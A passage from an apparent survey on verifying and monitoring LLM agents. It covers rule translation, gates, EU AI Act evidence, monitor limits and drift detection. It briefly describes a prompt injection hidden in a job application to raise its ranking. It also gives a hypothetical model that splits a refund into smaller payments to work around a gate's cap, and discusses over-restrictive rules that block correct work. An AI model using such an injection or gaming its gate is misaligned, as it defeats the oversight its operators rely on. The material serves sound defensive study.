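Every finished rule has an annotation that names its source. The allergy-check rule has `@source("policy.md§5.12")`, which points to a section of the policy. Other rules have annotations such as `@source("tools.py:1223")`, which points to a line of code. A language model copied these rules from the server that Hong and colleagues had built, because Mondl and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with that server.

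The rule annotated on line 1223 requires any priority on an order for a medical service to be "stat", which means immediately. The policy requires nearly the opposite, since it lets the agent mark an order as urgent only if the user asked for this. In a hospital, the rule would block every order marked as routine. It fired 280 times in the tests. Anyone who follows the annotation can see that the rule was copied from the code of a test server and that no clause of the policy supports it.

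Mondl and colleagues tested the rules on recorded runs of the medical assistant. In the baseline runs on ordinary tasks, the agent tried to write to a patient's record in 84 of 300 runs, and the rules would have blocked 79 of those 84 (94 per cent). Mondl and colleagues take the high rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 requirements that Hong and colleagues had enforced by hand.

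The rate could equally mean that the gate is too restrictive, since a gate that refused every write would score 100 per cent on this measure. These tasks are routine requests, and none is designed to tempt the agent into a violation.

Some of the blocks were probably right. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it writes, and an agent can easily skip those steps. But the rules also blocked 85 of the 86 runs that included a write and already had the hand-written checks in force. With those checks, the agents in Hong and colleagues' study completed 67 per cent of all the tasks. Unless their failures were concentrated in the runs with a write, the Cedar rules would have blocked a good deal of correct work.

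One rule looks likely to cause the same kind of deadlock as the authentication rule in NOMOS. The policy requires the agent to stop after a tool error, report it and propose safe next steps. The formal rule blocks every tool call while the last tool result is an error. If only another tool result can clear the error, a single failed lookup would block all tool use for the rest of the session.

Replaying old runs cannot show how much work the agent would lose in practice, because a live agent might ask for the missing confirmation and then finish the task. Mondl and colleagues did not measure this loss. They report from field tests that developers tend to switch off protection altogether when the rules are too narrow, which is a good reason to measure the loss.

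### Deciding what the rules must allow

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, deal with over-restriction directly. Before their system writes a policy, it works out which requests the policy must allow (the floor) and which it may allow at most (the ceiling). A correct policy then satisfies

floor ⊆ permitted requests ⊆ ceiling

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. For the shop, the floor might include an 80-euro refund to a customer whose parcel has arrived, and the ceiling might exclude any payment to a new account. A policy that blocks everything stays below the ceiling but fails the floor because it blocks that refund too.

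A language model proposes one small formal condition for each requirement. A reviewer, who can be a person or another language model, sees the condition in plain English next to its source sentence and approves or rejects it. A program calculates the floor and ceiling from the approved conditions before the language model writes the policy. Cedar's analysis software then compares the policy with both limits for every possible request. If a comparison fails, the model receives feedback on whether to tighten or loosen the policy, usually with an example of a request the policy decides wrongly.

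Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements for which they had a correct policy. It produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases (89 per cent), while the same language model alone did so in 132 (66 per cent). The requirements were easier than most real ones, because a language model had written them from structured descriptions and they were unusually explicit.

Of the other 22 cases, three did not finish. In the remaining 19, the policy passed all its checks but was still wrong, because the floor or ceiling it was checked against misstated the requirement. In 16 of them, the floor required access that the correct policy denies. Careful reviewers might have caught some of these errors, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

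### Ways to check a translation

The mistake about basic economy bookings makes a useful test of the methods for checking whether a rule is faithful to its source.

An expert who knows the clause on cabin changes should notice that the rule wrongly forbids them, but review can miss this mistake. The hand-written airline rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison also contained it, so the two sets of rules agreed on this point and both were wrong. Review probably works best when the expert has the whole policy at hand and looks for exceptions to each rule.

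ToolGuard, the system of fixed program code that the PolicyGuard tests used for comparison, has a language model write examples of permitted and forbidden actions, then rewrites its code until the code handles them correctly. If the model left the cabin clause out of the code, it may well leave it out of the examples too. Tests written from the policy by someone who has not seen the code are more likely to reveal the mistake.

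Software can also translate a rule back into prose. The basic economy rule might come back as "Customers with basic economy tickets may not change their flights or their cabin", and a reader who knows the policy would notice that the last three words are wrong. Some researchers automate the check by having a model rebuild the formal rule from the prose and comparing the result with the original. Vatsa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the rebuilt policy was equivalent to the original in 45.8 per cent of cases for ordinary language models and 93.7 per cent for models that reason at length before they answer. A match shows that the prose describes the rule correctly, but a wrong rule can also produce a match, so a person still has to compare the prose with the policy.

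Replaying past runs finds rules that would disrupt normal work. For each rule and each tool it applies to, NOMOS calculates the share of calls in successful runs that the rule would have blocked, and reports any pair that reaches 90 per cent. This check exposed a serious mistake in the telecoms rules. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but NOMOS had produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The rule passed every structural check, but it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

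Replay did not flag the basic economy rule because the rule blocked too small a share of the calls. The 90 per cent threshold is also weakly justified, since Yu and colleagues chose it to fit the one fault they already knew about. The airline rules would have blocked five of six bookings in successful runs, just under the threshold. Most of the refusals in the airline replay involved a second change after a single confirmation, so they may be correct, but someone should look at such a case before the gate goes into service. Counting blocked calls also cannot reveal a rule that blocks too little.

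### What a proof starts from

Proof is the most exact of these methods. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, have a language model write three things in Lean, the proof-checking language that Tether uses. The model writes a specification of the policy, a program called a verifier that checks the agent's actions, and a proof that the two agree:

for every case *x*, the verifier reports a violation of *x* ⇔ *x* breaks the specification

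The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when". Lean checks the proof, so a person has to read only the specification, which should be much shorter than the verifier.

The specification needs this reading because the proof says nothing about the policy text. Suppose a language model formalises the shop's right to withhold a refund, which lasts only while the shop has neither the goods nor proof of sending:

mayWait = not goodsBack **and** not proofReceived

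The model could easily write this instead:

mayWait = not goodsBack **or** not proofReceived

A customer supplies proof of sending on day 3, but the parcel doesn't arrive until day 20. Under the correct condition, the shop's right to wait ends on day 3 and it has to pay by day 14. Under the other condition, it may wait until day 20. Lean would accept a proof for either version, because the proof compares the verifier with whichever specification is supplied. The proof cannot start from Article 13 itself, because Article 13 is in ordinary legal prose and Lean can handle only statements with exact semantics.

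The choice of vocabulary can cause the same problem. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a web app where band members may download their own band's album. If the formal vocabulary records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download every album. The error will pass all later checks, because the vocabulary cannot express which band a user belongs to.

Bhat and colleagues tested their verifiers on a version of τ²-bench's telecoms tasks in which the agent receives the customer's information at the start. They used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters.

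| Verifiers | Tasks completed (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2 |
| From the written policy | 42.1 |
| From the policy and past runs | 71.1 |
| From the policy, past runs and the task description | 87.7 |

The verifiers in the table were Python programs that people had validated. Lean verifiers generated automatically, with proofs, reached 83.8 per cent, which was close to the result for the human-checked programs.

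But most of the improvement came from rules that are not in the written policy. For example, the policy told the agent to add at most 2 gigabytes of data to a customer's plan, but the task required exactly 2. Even a perfect translation of the policy would have kept "at most". An organisation that finds such a gap should correct the policy as well as the code. Otherwise its agent will follow a rule that has no source, and the next reviewer of the trace links may reasonably delete that rule.

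### Leaving the policy in prose

An organisation can also skip the translation by giving a language model the policy and the record of a run and asking whether the agent complied. Yu and colleagues tried this while checking their hand-written rules. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the conversations leading up to 160 recorded calls. For 159 of these calls, it gave a verdict on the clauses that the formal rules covered.

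The model and the formal rules agreed on only about half of the calls. The sample was chosen to include many violations, so this rate does not show how often either is right in general. Yu and colleagues then worked out the disputed facts from the records where they could.

| Explanation of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The language model got a fact wrong | 30 |
| The clause allows more than one interpretation | 43 |
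| The formal rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

Several of the model's errors involved simple facts. For instance, it judged four bookings too old for a 24-hour cancellation window, although the customers had made them 23 hours earlier. A newer model would probably make fewer such errors, but ordinary code doesn't make them if it has the right dates. Most of the disputes over interpretation were about confirmations, such as whether a single "yes" covers several changes. The policy's owner has to settle that question whichever method is used to check the agent.

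The language model was more useful for finding what the formal rules had left out. Given the full policy, it flagged 14 calls that the formal rules had accepted, citing clauses that nobody had formalised. Other calls it flagged led Yu and colleagues to the three missed violations, including a refund to the wrong card. After they added two rules to cover these cases, the measured violation rate for the gated retail agent rose from 3.3 per cent to the published 6.9 per cent.

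## What evidence of compliance do regulators ask for?

Regulators have little use for a proof or a test result unless it relates to a legal duty. For agents in the European Union, many such duties come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act sets few requirements for most AI systems but many for "high-risk" ones, and providers of high-risk systems must keep evidence that the systems meet each requirement. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A shop that builds its own refund agent is both a provider and a deployer.

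### The use decides the duties

As *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains, the Act regulates AI systems and has no separate legal category for agents. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. An agent built on a language model easily fits this definition. An agent that only carries out plans written by engineers may fall outside it, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules defined by people.

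The refund agent has light legal duties. Under Article 50, customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and generated text may need a machine-readable mark. The EU's data protection law also applies because orders and messages contain personal data. The agent would become high-risk if the shop also used it to judge whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

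Suppose the shop uses a second agent to hire warehouse staff. It reads applications, ranks candidates, arranges interviews and sends rejections. This agent may use the same language model and kinds of tool call as the refund agent, but it is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of this category.

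It can be hard to tell which agents are exempt. An agent that only finds a free hour for an interview may qualify for an exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but one that decides who gets an interview does not. The Commission published draft guidelines on such questions in 2026, which cover classification thresholds and the role of human oversight, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

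A new use can also shift the duties to someone else. If the shop bought a general customer-service agent and used it to rank job applications, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system. Suppliers of general-purpose agent platforms cannot know how every customer will use the platform, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises them either to exclude high-risk uses, by contract and by technical means, or to design for the most demanding use they can foresee.

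### Evidence for a recruitment agent

Most of the evidence discussed here concerns six of the Act's requirements. The table pairs each with a record or check that could help show it has been met.

| Article | Possible evidence | What it leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | List of risks, each linked to a rule and a test | Risks that nobody listed |
| 11: Technical documentation | Design description, trace matrix, signed test reports | Whether the agent in use matches the description |
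| 12: Logging | Automatic record of tool calls, gate verdicts and rule versions | Why the language model gave a candidate a low score |
| 14: Human oversight | Proof that no rejection goes out without a recruiter's decision | Whether the recruiter considered the case |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test results, simulated attacks, proofs about the gate | Performance on unusual applications; new attacks |
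| 17: Quality management | Written procedures and audits of whether staff follow them | Whether a particular agent behaves properly |

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. For example, the agent might mark applicants down for an employment gap spent on parental leave. The provider could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the gap, and require the two scores to match within a set margin in 99 per cent of pairs. A satisfiability check would show whether the formal rules allow the agent to reject anyone because of such a gap. Neither check would cover a risk that the provider had overlooked, such as the agent misreading scanned certificates.

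The provider must draw up the Article 11 documentation before marketing the system. If the agent uses a rented language model, part of that documentation may depend on the model's supplier. The supplier has its own duties under the Act, including technical documentation, and the agent's provider must account for the model's known limitations in its risk management.

Article 12 requires automatic logging throughout the system's lifetime. A good log would let an investigator establish which version of the agent ranked a candidate, which rule applied and who approved the rejection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that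 reliably meet all three requirements. Even a complete log would not explain why a candidate scored low. The language model can generate an explanation, but it may not describe the calculation that produced the score.

A gate gives strong evidence of compliance with part of Article 14. If every rejection must pass through it, engineers can prove that none goes out before a recruiter has approved it. But the Act also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and it mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruiter who handles 400 proposed rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The provider could test the recruiters' oversight by adding fictitious applications from clearly qualified candidates, marked for rejection, and counting how many of these rejections they overturn. If they overturn only 12 out of 40, the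 approval step provides little effective oversight, even if the proof about the gate is sound.

An overall accuracy figure under Article 15 can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose the agent agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters on 950 of 1,000 applications, or 95 per cent. Fifty of the applicants have foreign diplomas, and the agent gets 25 of them wrong, along with 25 of the other 950. Its accuracy is then 50 per cent for applicants with foreign diplomas and 97.4 per cent for the rest. The provider should therefore report results for each group that the agent might treat differently, and include enough test cases from the smaller groups.

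Article 15 also covers cybersecurity, where gates offer only partial protection. In an attack called prompt injection, an applicant could hide a sentence in a CV that instructs the agent to rank it first. A gate can stop the agent from sending other candidates' files to the attacker, because that would take a forbidden tool call. But the agent is allowed to give candidates high scores, so the gate doesn't block a manipulated score. The provider would have to look for hidden text separately and test whether it changes the ranking.

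In most cases, nobody outside the company checks all this before the agent goes into use. For recruitment systems, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself and sign a declaration that the system meets the requirements. An authority can demand the documentation and logs later. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone has this role for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those within very large online platforms and search engines.

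### Harmonised standards

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, and it leaves the methods of risk management largely open. The EU often regulates products this way, putting general requirements in the law and technical details in harmonised standards.

The Commission first asks a recognised European standards organisation to write a standard. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards. The Commission then assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a *presumption of conformity*.

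The presumption mainly saves the provider from arguing that its own method is good enough. An authority can still find that a particular system breaks the law. Standards are voluntary, so a provider may use another method if it documents how that method meets the requirements. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, does not give the provider this presumption, because the Official Journal does not list that standard for the Act.

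By late October 2026, the Official Journal listed only one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its listing to 14 October.

| Subject | Article | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Listed in the Official Journal |
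| Risk management | 9 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | In development |
| Bias | 10 | In development |

The only standard that so far gives a presumption of conformity concerns the company more than the agent. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers how an organisation defines, implements and maintains its quality management system. The draft that CEN and CENELEC released for public comment required providers to identify every requirement that applies to each of their systems and choose how to meet it. A company could do this carefully and still have no agreed measure of whether its recruitment agent is accurate enough.

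The standards are well behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay helped persuade legislators to postpone the high-risk duties. They explain in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

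That regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including the recruitment agent, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under these duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The duty to tell customers about the AI was not delayed, and has applied to the refund agent since 2 August 2026.

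Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the drafting process and that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent. It wants the Commission to require publication of the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents.

In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and assess the results, but described standardisation as a "private, independently operating activity". Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and advisers but do not take part in drafting. The Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that the responsible department held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

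The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised a public interest in access to finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

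Her request matters in practice to anyone checking an agent, because a standard that defines effective oversight is an interpretation of Article 14, and the presumption gives that interpretation considerable force. Who wrote the standard matters at least as much as who approved the shop's own reading of "without undue delay", since thousands of companies will use it.

### Proof as evidence in aviation

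Aviation regulators already accept formal proof as part of the evidence that software complies. DO-178C, published by the US standards organisation RTCA in 2011, sets out how to develop and verify aircraft software, and authorities in the United States and Europe recognise it as a way to show compliance. It has five levels, and the most demanding applies to software whose failure could cause a crash.

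At that level, engineers have to show through tests that each condition in a program's decisions affects the outcome on its own. For a decision such as `goodsBack or proofReceived`, three tests are enough: one with both conditions false, one with only the first true and one with only the second true. Engineers also have to keep trace links between requirements and code in both directions.

DO-333, a supplement from the same year, allows formal analysis to replace some of the reviews and tests. The team has to write its model and properties in a notation with exact semantics, and justify every assumption. The method must also be *sound*, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The team still has to run some tests on the actual computer, because a proof about the source code doesn't show that the compiled program works with the hardware. Airbus had used proofs in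 place of some unit tests for the A380 before the supplement appeared. The Rules of the Air study aimed to produce certification evidence for an agent's explicit decisions.

DO-333 relies on engineers being able to specify what each part of the software should do and check the part against that specification. No such specification exists for any group of weights in a language model. A requirement such as "Rank the most suitable candidates first" is also far too imprecise for a program to prove.

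Test coverage is also much less informative for language models. The code that runs a model performs largely the same multiplications for every message, so one job application could exercise nearly all of it. Whether the model ranks applicants fairly depends on the weights and the input, which code coverage does not measure.

The gate and the timer around an agent are ordinary software, so they are much closer to what DO-333 assumes. A regulator could reasonably demand a formal proof for the gate that holds back rejections and ask for statistical evidence about the rankings.

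### Does the Act fit agents?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the Act's general duties already cover agents. Legislators avoided definitions tied to one technology so they would not have to revise them whenever designs changed. Tool use and long chains of actions increase familiar risks, and the duties on risk management, oversight and cybersecurity apply to those risks whatever the system's design. The planned standard on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous a system is. The draft cybersecurity standard gives the example of an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

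*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace.

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", in a report that *AI Agents Under EU Law* quotes. Legal scholars have argued that the Act assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved, whereas an agent may adapt, delegate work and act through other companies' tools. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and its help desk called its views on them "only preliminary". The January 2026 draft of the cybersecurity standard also does not reflect important surveys of attacks on agents, which appeared too late.

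Both arguments can be right, because a broad legal duty can cover a risk that a standard omits. Suppose the recruitment agent uses another company's agent to check a candidate's work history, and the candidate is rejected because that agent confuses them with someone of the same name. If the logging standard required each company to record only its own system's events, both companies could follow it without any record linking the rejection to the mistake. Article 12 might well require more, but a provider that had followed the standard would be presumed to comply.

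Outsiders can't easily judge whether the standards will have gaps like this, because most of the early drafts are confidential. *AI Agents Under EU Law* mostly infers what a standard would have to contain from the Act's requirements, which is weaker evidence than the text of a standard. The criticism is therefore more convincing as a warning about the standards than as an objection to the Act's duties. Providers can already start on the inventory the paper recommends, which lists an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

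## Does a check still hold when the agent changes?

A proof or a test report describes an agent as it was on the day of the check. A month later, any of these things may have happened to the shop's refund agent:

- The supplier has replaced its language model or trained it further.
- Its memory has filled with notes about past customers, or someone has edited its prompt.
- The payment service has changed what its refund tool does.
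- The shop has started selling in another country, or a postal strike has slowed the parcels.
- The legislator has changed a deadline, or a manager has changed the fraud policy.

The table shows which earlier results the shop can keep. The column on design proofs applies to agents with explicit decision logic.

| Change | Trace links | Consistency | Design proof | Gate guarantee | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
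| Model | Review links to prompts and tests | Holds | Repeat if the proof covered the replaced part | Holds | Repeat |
| Memory or prompt | Review links to prompts and tests | Holds | Holds if the proof covered every possible memory | Holds | Repeat |
| Tools | Review links to the tool | Holds, unless a rule describes the tool | Holds for decisions, not for their effects | Holds only if each call still does the same thing | Repeat where the tool is involved |
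| Environment | Review the linked assumptions | Holds for the circumstances already considered | Holds while its assumptions are true | Holds while the gate's facts are true | Repeat if new cases differ from the old |
| Rules | Review the changed rows | Repeat | Repeat for the new rules | Repeat for the new rules | Repeat for the new rules |

A consistency result still holds after most changes to the agent because the check doesn't involve the agent. Test results hold after the fewest changes because they depend on the model, prompt, tools and environment all at once.

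### Replacing the model

A design proof establishes a statement of this form:

for every run *r* of agent *A*, *r* obeys the rule

If the shop replaces *A* with *B*, the statement remains true of *A* but may not be true of *B*. This applies even to small edits. The corrected refund agent, which has two plans, always requests a transfer once it has both the notice and the goods. If a programmer later deletes the plan that the notice triggers, the old fault returns, and the old proof does not cover the edited agent.

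A proof about a gate covers more:

for every agent *A* and every run *r* of *A* behind the gate, *r* obeys the rule

The proof that no order receives more than 500 euros without approval depends only on which payments the gate permits, not on how the agent chooses its tool calls. It therefore still holds if any other agent replaces *A*.

Suppose a customer is owed 700 euros and no reviewer has approved the refund. The old model requested approval in such cases. The new model requests 700 euros, and the gate refuses. It then requests 350 euros, which the gate permits, and another 350, which the gate refuses because the total would be 700. Finally it requests 150 euros, which the gate permits. The shop has now refunded exactly 500 euros on the order, so the guarantee holds. But the shop has a duty to repay the full 700 euros, and it still owes the customer 200.

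Changing the model does more damage where there is no tool call for the gate to block. The old model recognised all 200 sample withdrawals, so it probably missed no more than about 150 in 10,000. That result does not apply to the new model. If the new model misses 4 per cent of withdrawals, 400 customers a year will send a notice that starts no timer and leads to no tool call. The shop therefore has to repeat the test before it switches models. This fault does not affect customers who use the withdrawal button.

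A growing memory can have a similar effect even if no new version is released. If the agent tested well with an empty memory and has since stored a note that "customers who mention sizing usually want an exchange", it may start to misread withdrawals. The test should therefore use a copy of the agent's current memory.

### Changing what the payment tool does

Suppose the shop keeps its model, but the payment service starts resending any payment that the bank does not confirm within 30 seconds. One afternoon the bank is slow and carries out both payments. The agent has requested 400 euros, the gate has set `paid` to 400, and the service has reported success, but 800 euros have left the shop's account without a reviewer's approval.

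The proof about the gate is still correct, since `paid` is below 500. The fault is in the domain assumption that `paid` equals the money that has left the account. It was true on the day of the proof, but the payment service later made it false without any change to the gate.

Another update could break a rule that the gate doesn't check. The shop relied on the payment service to return money to the customer's original card. If the service starts issuing store credit when a card has expired, those refunds will violate the requirement to use the original means of payment. The gate won't detect the change because it receives the same order number and amount as before.

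The shop could compare `paid` with its bank statement every night. This would reveal the first double payment, though not prevent it, and let the shop stop further refunds until someone fixes the tool.

### Two runs with the same record

Nobody could have detected the double payment from the gate's log alone, because the log contains a request for 400 euros, a permission and a report of success whether the bank paid once or twice.

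*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states this limit as a theorem about monitors. Let σ be everything in the record that a monitor can read, and let *E* and *E*′ be two possible states of the world outside the record. Suppose the run (σ, *E*) meets the goal and the run (σ, *E*′) does not. A monitor *M* that reads only the record must return the same verdict, *M*(σ), for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. The proof does not depend on how the monitor works or how much computing power it has. Adding a second monitor that reads the same record does not help.

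Their example is a coding agent that must update a service it reaches through an alias. If the alias secretly leads to a different service, the agent may see exactly the same responses as it would from the right one while it updates the wrong one. Authenticated information about the service's identity would distinguish the two cases.

The theorem applies only if both runs can occur, and Li and colleagues say that someone has to establish this for each deployment. It does not apply to whether the gate permitted an unapproved payment above 500 euros, because the log contains the amounts and approvals that settle this. It does apply to the double payment, but the shop can change that by adding the bank statement to the record, or by making the second run impossible with a bank that rejects any repeated payment with the same reference number.

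Logically, the theorem adds little to the observation that a monitor's verdict can depend only on the information it receives. Its value is practical. An organisation that has missed a failure may ask a more capable language model to review the same log, and the theorem shows when this must fail. Li and colleagues also give an exact test for whether extra information *Z* is enough. A correct verdict is possible if and only if all possible runs with the same σ and *Z* have the same correct verdict. Engineers can use this test to decide what to log.

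The theorem doesn't prevent the shop from estimating how often double payments happen by comparing a random sample of 300 payments with the bank's records. It also doesn't show that a human has to do the checking, despite the paper's title, since a bank statement is data from another computer. Li and colleagues argue for human judgement separately, based on who has the authority to set an agent's goals.

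They also prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether the system will keep its goal forever, even when given the system's description. The proof uses a system that simulates a computer program and switches to a different goal if the program ever stops. Predicting whether the system will switch would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. This result is consistent with the proof about the refund gate, which covers runs of any length but only for one simple program.

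### A gate's silence as evidence

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) proves a related result about enforcement. When an organisation first authorises an agent, it expects a certain pattern of behaviour, such as mostly reading data and rarely changing it. A gate reports only whether an action broke a rule, so two runs with no violations produce the same report even if only one fits the expected pattern. The reports alone therefore cannot show whether the agent still behaves as expected.

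The theorem needs a stronger premise than the one Fernandez states, which is only that some runs fit the expected behaviour and some do not. If the expected behaviour is simply "no violation", the gate's report shows exactly which runs fit. The proof also depends on the assumption that the organisation expects something of the run as a whole that the rules do not cover. Fernandez also claims that every practical enforcement system judges actions one at a time against fixed rules. FORGE and Tether are counterexamples, since both take earlier events into account.

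Fernandez's result is also narrower than that of Li and colleagues. It applies to someone who sees only the gate's yes-or-no report, but most organisations can also read the log of tool calls. Fernandez's remedy uses that log to record the mix of tools and the depth of delegation in the agent's first 50 steps. It then scores later behaviour against this fixed baseline, and the score also includes the average risk of the tools in use.

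In one simulation, the share of low-risk tool calls fell gradually from 75 to 15 per cent. The rules raised no alarm in 300 steps, but the score crossed its threshold at step 256, about 200 steps after the change began. The lack of alarms is not evidence about real gates, because the rules forbade none of the six tools the simulated agent could use. A later experiment used LangGraph, a common agent toolkit, but a fixed program rather than a language model chose the tools.

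The fixed baseline is still a good idea. A detector that compared the agent with its own recent behaviour became less sensitive as the new behaviour filled the detector's history, and its score fell from 0.388 to 0.270. The shop would have to interpret such scores with care, because the share of refund calls will rise in January, when many people return presents, even if the agent works perfectly.

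### Checking again during operation

If the record is not enough, someone has to bring in outside information from time to time. Li and colleagues calculate how far apart these checks may be. Suppose each step of a long task is correct with probability at least *p*, given that all earlier steps were correct. The probability that *L* steps in a row are correct is then at least *p*^*L*. To keep this figure at or above a target τ, the number of steps between checks can be at most

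*L*\* = ⌊ln τ / ln *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, the limit is 13 steps. The value of *p* comes from measurements on a particular agent, so a model swap makes it obsolete. If the new model's *p* is only 0.90, the limit falls to 6 steps, and a check every 13 steps would guarantee an error-free stretch only 25 per cent of the time.

The idea of checking a deployed system against the limits of its approval is older than current agents. In 2018, Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that a robot should carry a self model, which describes its own parts, and a safety model, which describes the conditions under which a regulator had certified it. Monitors would compare the two during operation. The robot could then detect that it had left the certified limits, or was about to, and take precautions,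 but it would not renew its own certificate.

One example is a drone that has to report its status to the ground at least once a second. In the drone's self model, the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the drone cannot send and warns the agent. The agent may find that only receiving has failed and carry on, or it may have to land.

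The monitor's conclusion does not follow from the formula. An antenna that cannot do both tasks may still do one, so the drone might still be able to send. Fisher and colleagues describe an architecture but report no experiment, and they expected engineers to write the first monitors by hand. The approach suits robots whose parts have clear specifications. It is much harder to apply to a language model because there is no specification for its weights.

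### Probing tools for changes

Tools are easier to compare with their descriptions, because one can call them and look at the answers. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Such a tool can change its behaviour while its name and description stay the same.

When an organisation first approves a tool, ProbeID sends the tool up to 512 test inputs and stores the answers. Before later use, it resends a secret random selection of those inputs. It removes details expected to vary, such as timestamps, and measures how much the new answers differ from the old ones. If the average difference is too large, it rejects the tool.

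If a change affects a fraction φ of the inputs, the chance that at least one of *m* random probes reaches it is

1 − (1 − φ)^*m*

If a change affects one input in twenty, 32 probes would include at least one affected input about 81 per cent of the time. The check may still miss the change, because its threshold has to tolerate some ordinary variation. In a test with the full set of probes, changes of this size went undetected on 14 of 22 local tools.

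Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks in which some tools had been replaced by altered versions. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the tasks without ProbeID's probes, and in nine with them. The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose changes no probe reached, and those tools would have passed however many probes ProbeID had sent. The benchmark counted every task as a success whether or not the agent received wrong values, so an organisation that watched only the completion rate would not have noticed them.

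Chen and colleagues also followed 59 real tools for eleven weeks, with the software fixed at exact versions. Seven tools still returned different answers. Three were weather tools with legitimate updates, and one recommended pages of Amazon's technical documentation. The other three changed after a reinstallation because they depended on a component whose version was not fixed. They found no sign of malice, but the result shows that an unchanged version number is weak evidence of unchanged behaviour.

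ProbeID would only partly help the refund agent. Probes have to be harmless, so the shop could test the tool that looks up orders but could not send 512 refunds to check whether the payment tool still works. A test version of the payment service would avoid paying real refunds but might not have the new retry. Even a probe of the real service would miss the double payment if the service returned the same message as before, because ProbeID compares only the answers.

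### Tying each result to what it depends on

Once the shop learns of a change, it has to work out which results to withdraw. Repeating every check is safe but takes a lot of work. To repeat only some, the shop needs to know which prompt and model each one used, and a note that "the refund tests passed in May" leaves that out.

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) attaches each result to the exact content that was checked. The system stores a hash of every item the result depends on, such as an entry in a price table. A hash is a short code calculated from the item's content, so it changes when the content does. After an update, the system recalculates the hashes. If they all match the stored ones, the result is unaffected. If any differ, the result is affected and needs a new check. If something has changed but the new content is unavailable, the system marks the result *unprovable*.

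The experiment used seven artificial code repositories, each with 96 functions that had passed an earlier check. An update then changed some data and withheld some of the new values. A language model had to decide which earlier results still held. The table shows the median F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight.

| What the model received | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
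| Results tied to exact content | 1.000 | 1.000 |
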